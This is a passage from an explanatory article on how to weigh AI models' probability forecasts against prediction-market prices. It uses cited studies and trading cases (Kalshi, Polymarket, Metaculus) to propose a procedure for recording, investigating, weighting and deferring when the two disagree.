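In some markets, the consensus deserves no weight. *Prediction Markets Underperform Simple Baselines For Infectious Disease Forecasting* (Dudley and Magdaleno, 2026) compared 16 weekly Polymarket markets on US flu hospitalizations with FluSight, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's combination of forecasts from research groups. The blend of the two with the best Brier score gave the market no weight. In the first market, traders put almost 8% of the probability on outcomes that were already impossible because a season's cumulative total can't fall. For measles, a standard statistical model using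 only past case counts beat the market in every month tested.

A typical week's flu market had only about $15,000 to $25,000 in trading volume. The comparison may be slightly unfair to the traders, since it averages all of each market's prices, including the early ones. But it shows why a forecaster should not automatically treat a displayed price as a strong consensus.

One successful disagreement that Gu and colleagues report involved such a weak price. In March 2026, a Kalshi contract that would pay out if the quarterback Kirk Cousins stayed with the Atlanta Falcons or retired cost 78 cents. Claude Opus 4.6 estimated the probability at 3%, and Cousins neither stayed nor retired. The model had combined same-day reports that Atlanta was releasing him, that he wanted to keep playing and that the Arizona Cardinals needed a quarterback.

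The 75-point disagreement overstates Claude's advantage. "Yes" cost 78 cents and "No" cost 83 cents, so the market's own estimate could have been anywhere from 17% to 78%. At the 83-cent price for "No", Claude's advantage was 14 points.

In the Dallas rain market described earlier, the contract for more than three inches cost more than the one for more than two. If traders can buy at the displayed prices, "Yes" on two inches and "No" on three together cost less than a dollar, and at least one of them always pays. A gap like this suggests that few people are paying attention. At least one of the prices must be wrong, but the gap doesn't show which, so Gemini 3 still needed the weather data.

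In a third case, the trading agent at first agreed with the market that the US oil reserve would probably be reported below 415 million barrels, because the government had announced a large release. It then noticed that the weekly report gives the reserve's level as of 7 a.m. on Friday, and that the first contracts for the release had been awarded only that Friday. It reversed its forecast and bought "Yes" at 12 cents, and the next report showed 415.44 million barrels.

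In all three cases, the AI could cite a public fact that the price did not seem to reflect. But Gu and colleagues chose these cases because the AI succeeded in them. Language models can produce a plausible reason for almost any forecast. When forecasts by Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.6 differed from the price by more than 90 points, they were right only 3% of the time.

### A procedure for handling disagreements

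The first step is to record the AI's forecast, averaged over several runs, before it sees the price. Its search results should exclude exchange websites and quoted odds. *Foresight Arena* (2026) requires agents to commit to a forecast by a deadline, then compares it with the midpoint between the best offers to buy and sell at that moment. Both offers are also worth recording, since the Cousins midpoint of about 48% would have hidden the 61-point gap between them.

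If the AI has already seen the market price, blending its forecast with that price counts the price twice. In the worked example, the AI's own estimate was 20%, the price was 10%, and giving the AI a third of the weight produced a blend of 13%. If the AI had instead seen the price and moved to 13% by itself, applying the same weight would produce 11%, and most of the AI's information would be lost.

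The next step is to look for the reason behind any large disagreement. This starts with checking the exact terms of the contract, the dates they cover and the source that will decide the outcome. The AI should then search for evidence that the price is right, and compare the time of any important news with the time of the last trades. If the price moved when the news came out, traders have probably taken it into account. It also helps to record whether the AI found a specific fact that someone else can verify. After enough questions have resolved, these records will show whether disagreements based on such facts deserve more weight than the rest.

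The third step is to recalibrate the price and estimate the AI's weight from past questions, by subject and by time remaining. This takes more data than most developers will have. The standard error of the weight is roughly

√(blend's Brier score / (number of questions × average squared difference))

With scores and disagreements like those in *AIA Forecaster*, a standard error of 10 points requires about 240 independent questions. If the AI and the price typically differ by 10 points instead of 21, it requires more than 1,000. Splitting the questions by five subjects and three time ranges makes 15 groups, and each needs that many. The Vaticinus preprint shows how unstable such estimates can be. When it estimated each model's coefficient on two random halves of the same questions, the models' rankings had an average correlation of only 0.22.

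With limited data, it is safer to start from one overall weight and adjust it slightly for each group. Suppose the overall weight is 33%, and the estimate for new economic markets is 60% with a standard error of 20 points. If the true weights of different groups typically vary by 10 points, the group's own estimate should count for

10² / (10² + 20²) = 20%

The adjusted weight is then 33% plus a fifth of the 27-point difference, or about 38%.

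Finally, a developer should test the weights on questions that opened after the weights were fitted, and compare the blend with the recalibrated price. Detecting an improvement as large as the one in *AIA Forecaster* at two standard errors would take about 350 independent questions. The developer should repeat the test after changing the model or its search service, because Tao and colleagues found that switching search services alone changed a model's Brier score by up to 0.043.

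### When to defer to the market

The AI should give its own estimate little weight when traders may know something it can't look up. Suppose the AI and the price both put the chance of a company announcement at 20%, and the price then jumps to 60% without any news. The AI finds nothing new and stays at 20%. But an insider's trade would look exactly like this. If half of such jumps come from insiders who are right 90% of the time, and the rest mean nothing, the chance is

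0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 20% = 55%

The AI's research still supports 20%, but the jump is evidence too. A weight fitted to ordinary questions would not account for this, so contracts that insiders could easily trade need a separate group. Lee and colleagues suggest that hard-to-find information may be why all ten models were less accurate than the market price on politics and finance, but they didn't test this explanation.

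Deferring to the consensus also makes sense shortly before a market resolves. Traders watching a game or a vote count can react within seconds, while an AI may be reading pages that are hours old. For this reason, the agent in the Kalshi trial stopped trading three hours before resolution.

The exception is when a public fact already decides the question, as Nancy Lacore's candidacy did on Metaculus. The AI then has nothing left to predict, and the main risk is that it has misread the question's terms. Someone should check the evidence against the question's wording before the AI moves far from the consensus.
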